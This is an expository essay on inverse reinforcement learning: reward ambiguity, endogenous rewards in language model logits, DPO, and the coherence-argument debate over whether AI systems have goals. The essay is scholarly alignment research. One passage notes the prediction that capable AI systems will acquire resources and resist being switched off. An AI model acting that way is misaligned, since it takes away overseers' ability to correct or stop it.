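Suppose instead that an editing program replaces an initial B with A half the time. Under the log-probability reward, every state still has a soft value of zero, so the model should keep starting with B 20% of the time. Under the other reward, the large payoff after B arrives only half as often while the penalty for writing B stays the same, so the predicted frequency of B falls to 2%. The predictions differ because the shaping terms no longer cancel under the new transition rule.

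Even the prediction about bonuses depends on the discount and the temperature. If the bonus of 1 goes to whichever token follows B, then under the log-probability reward the model is predicted to start with B 40% of the time with no discounting and 20% with γ = 0. If we multiply the original rewards and the temperature by ten, a bonus of 1 for starting with B raises the frequency of B only to 22%. The choice of baseline doesn't affect these predictions as long as the baseline stays fixed, because choosing a different one only moves a term between the reward and the penalty.

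Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give conditions under which all the models that fit the data make the same prediction, assuming the discount and the distribution of shocks are known. The models agree on the effect of adding a specified amount to the payoffs or removing an option. They generally disagree on the effect of changing the transition rule, and they agree on the effect of changing payoffs by a percentage only under restrictive conditions. Even when a change has a predictable effect on behaviour, its effect on the agents' welfare may not be predictable.

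In one of their examples, a simulated firm can enter and leave a market. To estimate its payoffs, an economist has to assume a value, usually zero, for its running costs, its entry costs or the scrap value it recovers on leaving. If the economist wrongly sets running costs to zero, the market looks very profitable, so the estimated entry costs and scrap values have to be high to explain why the firm doesn't enter more often and stay longer. The estimated model still fits the firm's behaviour perfectly. But when the economist simulates a subsidy that covers a percentage of entry costs, the inflated estimates make it profitable to enter and leave repeatedly, so the model exaggerates the subsidy's effect. Setting scrap values to zero instead can lead the model to predict an effect in the wrong direction.

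The same thing happened with real data on American farmland. An earlier model of whether landowners plant crops had set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added data on land prices, which gave them a measure of the value of each state, and rejected that assumption. The old and new models predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted effects in opposite directions for a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertilizer tax.

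### Choosing one reward by convention

To measure how accurately a method recovers a reward, statisticians need a single reward to compare against. The log-probability reward would work, since it sets every v(s) to zero. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* instead picks the reward with the smallest mean square among all those that fit the policy, weighting each state-action pair by how often the observed agent visits it in the long run. This reward is unique, and the paper calls it the canonical least-squares reward.

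Suppose an agent returns to the same state after every action and chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. With a single state, shaping can only add the same constant to both rewards. At λ = 1, the log-probability rewards are −0.223 for A and −1.609 for B, and their average, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, is −0.500. Adding 0.500 to both minimizes their weighted mean square and gives canonical rewards of 0.277 for A and −1.109 for B.

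The least-squares rule makes every agent's canonical reward average zero, because adding a constant to the reward is a form of shaping when γ is below 1. We therefore can't use the canonical reward to judge whether an agent is doing well or badly overall. We also have to assume a discount and a temperature λ to compute it. Doubling λ doubles the canonical reward, and changing the discount generally changes it. The paper presents the rule as a way to select a representative and acknowledges that the underlying ambiguity remains.

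The method estimates this reward in two steps. It fits a policy to the observed actions by maximum likelihood, then takes logarithms and applies the least-squares rule. If the transition rule is known, the second step magnifies the errors of the first by at most a logarithmic factor. More data therefore brings the estimate closer to the canonical reward, but no closer to any reward the agent actually had. The paper also describes a variant that picks the fitting reward closest to a combination of features chosen in advance, such as distance travelled or fuel used. The choice of reward then depends on what the researcher already believes the agent cares about.

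Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) treat all rewards that differ only by shaping as one object, so they don't have to choose a representative. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, they measure error in the weights while ignoring changes that leave behaviour the same. This error, squared, shrinks in proportion to one over the number of observed trajectories.

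## What does the result say about language models?

A language model's probabilities determine the reward only up to one free number per state. The network also outputs logits, which contain exactly one more number per state than the probabilities. If we treat the logits as soft Q-values, they determine a single reward, so the model might seem to settle the choice of reward by itself.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed this reading to explain a method for training models on human preferences. They conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, but add that this reward may not be smooth or well-behaved.

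### From logits to rewards

Write q(s,a) for the logit of token a after text s, V(s) for the soft value computed from these logits, and sa for s followed by a. Without discounting, solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward gives

r(s,a) = q(s,a) − V(sa).

If the token ends the text, V(sa) is zero and the reward is the logit. Otherwise, we have to run the network twice to compute the reward, once on the text before the token and once on the text that includes it. The reward then depends on logits that the network hasn't yet computed when it produces the token.

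Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards and soft Q-functions correspond one to one in this process. (They measure randomness relative to a reference policy, which adds a term to the formula.)

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, reached the same formula from the training objective. Next-token training fits a policy by maximum likelihood, which can double as inverse reinforcement learning, as we saw earlier. The version they use, inverse soft Q-learning, looks for the Q-function that maximizes the sum of Q(s,a) − V(s) over the observed actions. For a softmax policy this sum is λ times the log-likelihood, so the logits of a trained model already solve the inverse problem. Li and colleagues call the resulting reward the "endogenous reward":

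r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(sa).

This is the log-probability reward plus potential shaping, so the values in the middle of a response cancel and its total reward is

λ log π(response|prompt) + V(prompt).

The endogenous reward ranks responses to the same prompt by how likely the model is to write them. Li and colleagues point out that a response that occurs often in the training data will get a high reward. Long responses tend to get low rewards, because each additional token lowers the probability of the whole response.

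### A constant that training ignores

Adding the same number to every logit in a state changes the endogenous reward but not the probabilities or the next-token loss. If we add c to all the logits after text s, the reward for every token that could come next rises by c, and the reward for the token that led to s falls by c. In the two-token example, adding 5 to both logits after B turns the log-probability reward into the reward that made the state after B worth 5.

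We can make such a change in a real network. The last layer multiplies an internal vector h(s) by a matrix with one row per token. Suppose the network doesn't also use this matrix to read its input. If we add the same vector w to every row, all the logits after a text s shift by the inner product of w and h(s), which varies from one text to the next. The altered network writes every text with the same probability as before but has different rewards for individual tokens.

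Rafailov and colleagues identify this free constant with the shaping potential. It doesn't affect comparisons between complete responses to the same prompt, but it matters when researchers want to use V(s) itself to measure how promising a partial text is. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write each logit as a Q-value plus a term C(s) that depends only on the text so far. They then assume that C(s) differs less than the value does between most pairs of texts.

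Their evidence for this is indirect. They fine-tuned a Llama-3 model on four separate portions of a dialogue dataset, computed the log-sum-exp of the logits after each step of solutions to 500 mathematics problems, and compared how the models ranked the steps. The four models' rankings agreed almost perfectly. They also correlated positively with those of other models, including Zephyr, which comes from a different base network. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation. However, the four models started from the same weights, so we would expect them to agree about C(s) too. The test also didn't check the rankings against whether the steps led to correct answers. Any choice of C(s) makes the logits exact soft Q-values for some reward, so we can only ask how large C(s) is once we have specified a reward.

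Training can pin the constant down if the loss depends on it. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote inverse soft Q-learning as the ordinary next-token loss plus a penalty on the square of

log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ V(sa),

with V in units of the temperature. This is the square of the endogenous reward along the training text. If the penalty has zero weight, we are back to next-token training and the constant is free. With a positive weight, training favours logits for which the rewards are small. This resembles the least-squares rule in the previous section, except that the penalty also changes the policy. In their experiments it brought small gains in task performance and more varied outputs. The reason to use it is that it trains better models, and it gives no independent ground for thinking that the resulting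 reward is the right one.

### What holds for any softmax model

The formula for the reward uses only logits, so it applies to models much simpler than a modern network. A bigram model generates each word based only on the previous one, using counts of how often each pair of words occurs in some text. Suppose that every pair occurs at least once, that "the" occurs 10,000 times and that "the cat" occurs 100 times. The model then writes "cat" after "the" with probability 0.01.

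If we use the logarithms of the probabilities as logits, the reward for writing "cat" after "the" is log 0.01, or −4.61, at λ = 1. If we use the logarithms of the pair counts instead, the softmax gives the same probabilities, but V after a word becomes the logarithm of how often that word occurs. The reward is then log 100 − log 200, or −0.69, which is the log-probability that an occurrence of "cat" follows "the". We can therefore describe the same table as rewarding words that are easy to predict from the previous word, or words that make the previous word easy to predict.

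The bigram model is an optimal soft Q-function in the sense that Rafailov and colleagues define. Li and colleagues' argument about inverse reinforcement learning also applies to it, because counting pairs gives the bigram model that maximizes the likelihood of the text. A randomly initialized network doesn't solve that inverse problem, because nobody has fitted it to any text, but it is still an optimal soft Q-function for some reward. If its probabilities are close to uniform over 50,000 tokens, each token has a log-probability of about −10.8, and the total reward of a text depends mostly on the text's length.

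Li and colleagues go beyond the identity by bounding the error of the endogenous reward. They assume that the people who wrote the training text followed a policy that is soft-optimal for an unknown true reward. For two responses of H tokens each, they convert the difference in total reward into a probability that one is preferred to the other. The probabilities computed from the endogenous and true rewards differ by at most λHε/2, where ε is the largest gap between the model's log-probability and the writers' log-probability for any token in any context. Since two probabilities never differ by more than 1, the bound is informative at λ = 1 and a length of 1,000 tokens only if ε is below 0.002.

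If the true reward can be anything, the assumption holds automatically, because any full-support policy the authors follow is soft-optimal for its own log-probability reward. By the bound, a model whose log-probabilities are close to the authors' will then rank responses much as the authors' log-probabilities do. This is true of any two close policies, and it doesn't show which responses are good.

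The assumption has content if someone specifies the true reward independently, for instance as the quality of a response. It then implies that people write each response with a probability proportional to exp(quality/λ), so equally good responses are equally common and better ones are more common. This claim about people is often false. If a popular misconception appears three times as often as the correct answer, a model that perfectly reproduced what people write would give the misconception a reward that is higher by λ log 3. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on its own endogenous reward risks reinforcing falsehoods that match its learned patterns.

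How well log-probability tracks quality is therefore an empirical question. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses, Li and colleagues report 70.2% accuracy for the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The same model reached 64.6% when asked whether a response was good, and the best of four purpose-trained reward models reached 70.1%. The endogenous reward's accuracy was high on safety (91.2%) and chat (84.7%) but not far above chance on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%). The model's developers had already trained it to give useful answers, so we can't infer from these figures what pretraining alone would achieve.

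The scores also differ from the total endogenous reward in the bound. For RM-Bench, Li and colleagues gave the first token a weight of 1 and multiplied the weight by 0.93 for each further token, down to a minimum of 0.03. With unequal weights, the values no longer cancel, so the free constant affects the score. Adding 10 to every logit for the second token would lower a response's score by 0.7 without changing the model's behaviour.

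Li and colleagues also trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The soft-optimal policy for this reward is the model itself, so training with the entropy bonus should leave the model unchanged. But their analysis of this step omits the bonus, and without it the best policy always writes the single most probable response. On this account, the model improves by concentrating on answers to which it already gave high probability, which helps if those answers are more often correct. They note that repeating the procedure would bring no further gain.

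### Do logits encode a reward for logic?

*LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that pretraining implicitly builds a reward in the logits that characterizes the logical consistency of the data. Its proof is again that next-token training and inverse soft Q-learning have the same objective. None of the premises involve logic, so the proof would work equally well for a collection of fallacies or for the bigram model. Another passage in the paper fits the mathematics much better. It calls this reward "blind to structural logic" because the reward measures how likely a step is, not whether it follows.

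The reward remains ambiguous even though the softmax forces the probabilities to sum to one, because they sum to one whatever constant we add to the logits. Both versions of the bigram model satisfy this condition, and their rewards differ.

Chen and colleagues' training method gets its information about correctness from outside the endogenous reward. It samples 64 solutions to each problem, keeps those that pass a check of the final answer, and pulls the model's logits towards a consensus of the remaining solutions. It also adds a "logic potential" to the endogenous reward through potential shaping, which can't change which policy is optimal as long as the potential stays fixed. On the MATH benchmark, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters scored 46.2% before training, 53.9% after training on the endogenous reward, and 65.2% with the full method. We would expect these results if the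 checked answers supply something that the endogenous reward lacks.

### Uses that need no claim about goals

The soft-Q reading has proved useful as a change of variables. The best-known example is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of responses without a separate reward model. In the older approach, developers first fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to earn a high reward while penalizing it, with weight λ, for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage.

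The derivation starts from the formula for a reward relative to a baseline, with the reference policy as the baseline. Adding up that formula over a response y to a prompt x gives a total reward of

λ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + v(x).

In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in the responses' total rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so v(x) cancels. The difference then depends only on the two policies, so developers can adjust π directly to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

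Suppose that λ is 1 and that training raises the probability of one response from 0.01 to 0.02 and lowers that of another from 0.04 to 0.02. The model is now equally likely to write either. But the ratios of new to old probability are 2 and ½, so the implied probability that a person prefers the first response is 2/(2 + ½), or 0.8.

The original derivation of DPO treated a whole response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues redid it token by token and showed that this form can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model. They also explain why the probabilities of preferred responses often fall during DPO. The average of λ log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from the reference policy is minus λ times a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can't be positive. If developers have just trained the reference policy on the preferred responses, the log-probabilities of those responses must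 fall on average as the policy moves away from it.

We can also use the ratio to recover a reward that developers used in training. If they trained a model on a known reward with a known penalty, and training reached the optimum, λ log(π/π_ref) gives the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. This prediction can fail because the developers wrote the reward down beforehand, whereas some reward can always be found to fit a full-support policy. A mismatch would show that training had stopped short of the optimum, or that we had the wrong penalty or reference policy.

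Rafailov and colleagues looked at such ratios for single tokens, but had no known reward to compare them with. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted a false salary and a false job level. In a model trained with DPO, the ratios changed mainly at the tokens with the errors. These ratios don't depend on the free constant. They measure a token's reward plus the change in value it causes, so a low ratio may reflect the token's consequences as well as its own reward. Their evidence is a few examples, which they describe as qualitative.

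In *Direct Value Optimization*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) used the reading to train models on whole steps of reasoning. They estimated the value of each step with a tree search that checked final answers, then adjusted the policy until the log-ratio for each step matched the estimated change in value. After three rounds, the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 74.6% to 80.6%. The values came from the search and the known answers, so the method works whether or not the original logits contained any estimate of success.

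### How well the implicit reward generalizes

Developers call the log-ratio an implicit reward model when they use it to score responses. In an explicit reward model, an additional linear layer computes the score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and loss, so they differed only in how they computed the reward.

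In one experiment, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer the ones that agreed. Both learned to rank these responses perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models had almost completely reversed the ranking.

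Razin and colleagues trace this to competition between tokens. Suppose training raises the probability of starting a response with "Yes". Because the probabilities must sum to one, other suitable first tokens, such as "Sure", lose probability. The implicit reward of a response that starts with "Sure" and means the same thing can therefore fall. The explicit reward depends on the internal representation, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens it didn't see in training.

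They also trained reward models on two larger datasets, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
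| Mathematics | Mathematics, different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse whenever the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, and the difference was by far the largest in mathematics. They did better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues don't explain why. A reward inferred from a model's probabilities may therefore describe which wordings training has made more likely, and we can't assume it applies to other wordings of the same content.

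Another possible explanation for the gap was that an implicit reward model has to learn to produce good responses as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models ranked valid routes above invalid ones in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more often than the explicit models, but never generated a valid route. This can happen because the implicit reward measures a change in probability. If training raises the probability of a valid route from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its reward rises by 6.9λ, but the model will still almost never write it.

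## How does this relate to the claim that any behaviour maximizes some utility function?

AI researchers were already debating a simpler, related claim that whatever an agent does, it maximizes some utility function. Unlike the soft-optimality theorem, this claim concerns ordinary maximization, without an entropy bonus.

The debate started from coherence arguments, which aim to show that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will do badly by its own standards. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap they like. Starting with an apple, they pay to swap it for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple. They are back to an apple and have lost three cents. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem makes the idea precise. If an agent's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions,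 one of which rules out circular preferences like these, the agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales describes how people get from here to predicting that highly capable AI systems will behave as if they maximize expected utility. Some add that such systems will acquire resources and resist being switched off, since both help with almost any goal.

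### The twitching robot

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that this last step doesn't follow. Take any policy that specifies one action a for every history h, where a history is everything that has happened so far. Then define

U(h,a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, and no agent can collect more, so the policy maximizes U. This holds for any policy, including that of a robot that only twitches or an agent that always picks the option labelled "A".

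It would be odd to say that the robot has the goal of twitching. A robot with that goal might guard its power supply so it could keep twitching. Shah's robot doesn't do this, and if it breaks down, its behaviour still maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to breaking down at exactly that moment. So a system can maximize some utility function without having goals in the ordinary sense.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar construction for a different purpose, which is to show that a reward for well-behaved AI exists in principle. Its example rewards the agent every few steps if and only if the agent's history belongs to the set of histories in which it behaves as intended.

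One of that paper's authors pointed out that Shah's version needs a correction. Suppose the policy is to press a button that ends the process at once, and to carry on forever if the button somehow goes unpressed. Pressing it yields a utility of 1. An agent that skips the button gets 0 for that step, but can then follow the policy and get 1 at every later step. With a discount of 0.9, those later steps are worth 9 in total, so the policy isn't optimal for U. The fix is to give 1 only if the whole history so far agrees with the policy, so that utility stays at zero after any deviation. Shah agreed, and noted that the original construction works if the process never ends.

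*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem in another way, with the reward we used earlier for greedy decoding and top-k sampling. This reward is 0 for every action that the policy sometimes takes and −1 for every other action. The policy always earns 0, and no agent can earn more, whenever the process ends. The reward also depends only on the current state and action, not on the whole history.

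### From certainties to probabilities

If a policy is deterministic, π(a|h) is 1 for the action it takes and 0 for all others, so Shah's utility is the policy's table of action probabilities. The log-probability reward is λ times the logarithm of these probabilities. For a deterministic policy, it would be 0 for the chosen action and minus infinity for the rest, and Skalse and colleagues in effect replace minus infinity with −1. The log-probability reward extends the same idea to policies that give every action a nonzero probability.

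The two constructions give different results when the policy is random. The table shows the optimal policy under each of several rewards for an agent that chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, with λ = 1 where there is an entropy bonus.

| Reward | For A | For B | Entropy bonus | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 if the agent ever takes the action, −1 if not | 0 | 0 | no | all policies tie |
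| Probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | no | always A |
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | yes | A 65% of the time |
| Log-probability | −0.223 | −1.609 | no | always A |
| Log-probability | −0.223 | −1.609 | yes | A 80% of the time |

Skalse and colleagues note that their reward picks out a single policy only if that policy is deterministic. For a policy with full support, their reward is zero everywhere, which is the constant reward under which every policy is optimal. Only the construction in the last row reproduces the agent's behaviour and excludes every alternative.

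The log-probability reward also needs no correction for processes that can end, since no policy scores higher than the agent's own once we count the entropy bonus. The problem returns if we add 1 to the reward at every step. Suppose an agent stops or continues with equal probability, and continuing leads to one more step with only one action available. With the extra 1 per step, at λ = 1 and without discounting, the soft-optimal policy continues 73% of the time instead of 50%.

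In discussing his argument, Shah settled on the example of a robot whose motors are controlled by a random number generator. Suppose it twitches left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. After a run of 100 twitches, we can assign utility 1 to the sequence that occurred and 0 to everything else. But the chance that the robot repeats that sequence on its next run is less than one in a quadrillion, so we will need a new utility function for that run. The log-probability reward stays the same on every run, at −0.357 for left and −1.204 for right. It could also be wrong, for instance if the robot goes left only half the time over the next 10,000 twitches. But that would only show that we misjudged the robot's probabilities, and the logarithms of the corrected probabilities would fit.

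The soft version is a stronger theorem, since it recovers action probabilities that the ordinary version ignores. But it is no better as evidence of goals, because in both cases we construct the reward from the policy and then observe that the policy does well on it.

### Describing outcomes finely enough

Philosophers had met the same difficulty in the theory of rational choice. In John Broome's example, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to go in a circle. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. With four outcomes instead of three, his preferences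 form a consistent ranking, with staying at home after turning down the mountains in last place.

But anyone can use this reply to defend any choices. James Dreier pointed out that if we distinguish outcomes this finely, the conditions of decision theory threaten to become trivial. No one could reveal circular preferences by their choices, since the choices take place at different times and between options that differ in some way. The fruit trader can say that an apple after two swaps is not the same thing as an apple at the start. Broome answered that we should count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This restores the theory's content, but we now need a view about which preferences are rational, and we can't get that from the consistency conditions.

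Soft-optimality has the same loophole. Suppose a trader sees two fruits at a time and chooses the apple over the banana, the banana over the cherry and the cherry over the apple, each with probability 0.8. If the reward depends only on the fruit received, the apple must be worth 1.39λ more than the banana, the banana 1.39λ more than the cherry, and the cherry 1.39λ more than the apple. The apple would have to be worth 4.16λ more than itself, so no such reward makes the trader soft-optimal. If the reward may also depend on which pair was on offer, the log-probability reward makes the trader soft-optimal. It gives log 0.8 for the usual choice in each pair and log 0.2 for the other.

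The cleaning robot that alternates its turns became soft-optimal in the same way, once the state included its last turn. In the token decision process, the state is the whole text so far, so two occurrences of the same word count as the same outcome only if the text before them is identical. A language model therefore can't show inconsistent preferences between tokens, however erratically it writes.

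### The conditional claim

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, reviewed Shah's argument and agreed that its core is true, but thought it missed what the people it criticized had meant. Kosoy read Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had popularized the coherence arguments, as claiming that if an agent has goals, expected utility maximization is the right mathematical model of it, not that coherence implies goals. Shah replied to objections like this that many readers had taken away the stronger claim, whatever its proponents intended, and that he had once heard it often.

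Kosoy also conceded that the conditional claim isn't very informative without further constraints, but sees this as a reason to look for better assumptions. John Wentworth's coherence theorem, which assumes limited resources, is one attempt.

The conditional doesn't carry over to soft-optimality unchanged, because an agent with goals may randomize without using softmax. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0 to an agent that takes the best one 90% of the time and otherwise picks among all three at random. It takes the best action with probability 0.933 and each of the others with probability 0.033. This policy has full support, so it is soft-optimal for its log-probability reward. But under that reward the second and third actions are equally good, and both are 3.33λ worse than the first, which misrepresents the agent's goal. To use soft-optimality as a model of goal-directed agents,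 we have to assume that the less value a mistake loses, the more often they make it.

### Training that grades outcomes

Yudkowsky himself replied that Shah had lost track of the argument. He argued that in almost any reinforcement learning environment where reward depends on later outcomes, strategies that go in circles score badly and training removes them, as evolution does in organisms. An agent could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would eliminate that preference long before the agent became capable.

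This argument is reasonable and may well be right about many systems. But it relies mainly on the fact that developers train AI by grading outcomes, which doesn't follow from any coherence theorem. Shah had said from the start that such additional reasons exist, and he objected to people leaving them out. He later wrote that he had come to think powerful AI systems were more likely to be goal-directed than he had thought when he made his own argument.

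For language models, the premise holds to different degrees at different stages of training. Next-token training scores each prediction against a fixed text and doesn't reward the outcomes the text leads to. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers scores an outcome, though a narrow one. If this training reaches its optimum with a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, we know which reward the model is soft-optimal for, but only because we know how its developers trained it. Interpreting its probabilities as soft-optimal therefore adds nothing to Yudkowsky's reply.

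### A pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, made two objections to Shah. The first is that he argued about logical implication, but probability is what matters. Coherence might rule out no behaviour and still make some behaviours much more likely than others. The second is that an agent can look coherent from outside without being coherent. Coherence is a relation between behaviour and the agent's actual preferences and beliefs, so an observer can't establish it just by inventing preferences that fit the behaviour.

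One of Grace's examples is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original membership offered. The program may like this exact sequence of purchases. But if it prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs them inconsistently from one decision to the next, then both the program and its makers have a reason to change it. Competition from less wasteful programs may also push it to change. Grace expects reform to leave an agent close to where it started but less conflicted. An agent that is indifferent to giving anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to start preferring one particular order of trades.

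Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and she observes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She also says the arguments don't obviously apply to a system that has nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. In the exchange that followed, she and Shah found that they mostly agreed. She was describing how an agent that weakly has goals, in that outcomes sometimes affect its decisions, might come to pursue them consistently. Shah was denying that mathematics alone can show that an intelligent agent will weakly have goals.

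Her first objection doesn't help with soft-optimality, because full support already guarantees that some reward fits the policy, and learning that one exists can't change any probabilities. Her second objection does apply. A policy always agrees perfectly with its own log-probability reward, so this reward never gives an agent or its makers a reason to change anything. We can say the gym program wastes a dollar only if we know independently that the program, or its user, prefers to keep money. Any pressure towards coherence must come from preferences that we identify in some way other than taking the logarithm of the policy.

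### What makes a real system a maximizer?

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants Shah's argument but proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximizer. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot. One that simulates the world and picks whatever maximizes the robot's contrived utility would be longer and no more accurate. But assuming that a chess program is trying to win makes its moves much easier to predict. Shah replied that this criterion can't by itself support an argument about danger, since many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal.

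The log-probability reward does badly on this test. A program that predicts behaviour from it must first compute the policy, which already gives the prediction, then take logarithms and undo them by solving for the soft-optimal policy. A soft-optimal description could be shorter than the direct prediction only if it used a different reward, one simple enough to write down without already having the policy.

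Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought both sides had skipped a harder problem. In a comment on Grace's essay, he wrote that we have no account of what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer. If we define utility by behaviour, Shah's construction applies and everything counts as a coherent maximizer. Grace appeals to internal preferences instead, but she identifies them by a tendency to favour some outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is also behaviour.

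Ngo compared utility to health points in video games, where a character dies when its points run out. We could prove theorems about health points, and they have some connection with real health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a theory of health points that worked for triage would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that it could help doctors set priorities, but worried about using it to understand how a liver works, since the concept has no clear meaning for cells or metabolic pathways.

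Of all the replies, Ngo's applies most directly to soft Q-values. These values are useful for deriving training methods such as DPO, much as health points might be useful for triage, but their usefulness doesn't show whether anything inside the network estimates future reward.

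## Does a fitting reward count as evidence of a goal?

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the hypothesis after the observation equal the odds before it times this ratio.

Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that some language model has goals, and then learn that its policy is soft-optimal for some reward. Such a reward is certain to exist whether or not the model has goals, because softmax gives the policy full support. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and we should still think there is a 30% chance that the model has goals.

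Every full-support policy is soft-optimal for some reward, so the existence of a fitting reward is no evidence of goals, though the behaviour itself might be. If someone specifies a particular reward before looking at the behaviour, predictions based on it can turn out wrong, so correct predictions can count as evidence for that reward.

### Naming the reward in advance

One hypothesis is that the mouse is soft-optimal for the cheese reward and temperature given earlier, so it turns towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Another is that it turns at random. We watch 20 runs, and the mouse turns towards the cheese in 16 of them. This sequence of turns has a probability of 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about 45 in a million, under the cheese hypothesis, and 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, under the random one. The likelihood ratio is 47, which would raise a prior probability of 30% for the cheese hypothesis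 to 95%. If the mouse had turned towards the cheese in only 10 runs, the ratio would have been 1 to 87, and the probability would have fallen from 30% to 0.5%.

Each of the 20 runs adds an average of 0.19 to the logarithm of the ratio. This average is the score MacDermott and colleagues give this mouse on their measure of goal-directedness.

The evidence gets weaker as we specify less in advance. If we average over every possible rate of turning towards the cheese instead of fixing the temperature, the ratio for 16 runs out of 20 drops from 47 to 10. If we also leave the reward open, the ratio can drop to one. There are about a million possible sequences of 20 turns, and we can construct a reward that makes any one of them almost certain. If these rewards are equally probable beforehand, the hypothesis that the mouse is pursuing one of them gives every sequence a probability of about one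 in a million, the same as random turning. We can pick out the reward that fits after watching the mouse, but its prior probability was only one in a million.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the rival hypothesis. Sixteen turns towards the cheese out of 20 favour a cheese-seeking mouse over a random one, but not over a mouse with a reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese, which may also turn that way 80% of the time. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Both explanations predict the whining, but they can differ about what the dog will do if the owner is clearly sceptical, so observing that would be more useful.

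Goal-like text from a language model raises the same problem. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) cautions against treating such text as evidence of goals, because these models learn to imitate people. A model might well write "I want to finish this proof" without wanting anything.

### What the intentional stance requires

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) asked whether the lectern in his lecture room had beliefs and desires. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett objected that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit. The log-probability reward has the same defect, since we need to know the policy before we can write down the reward.

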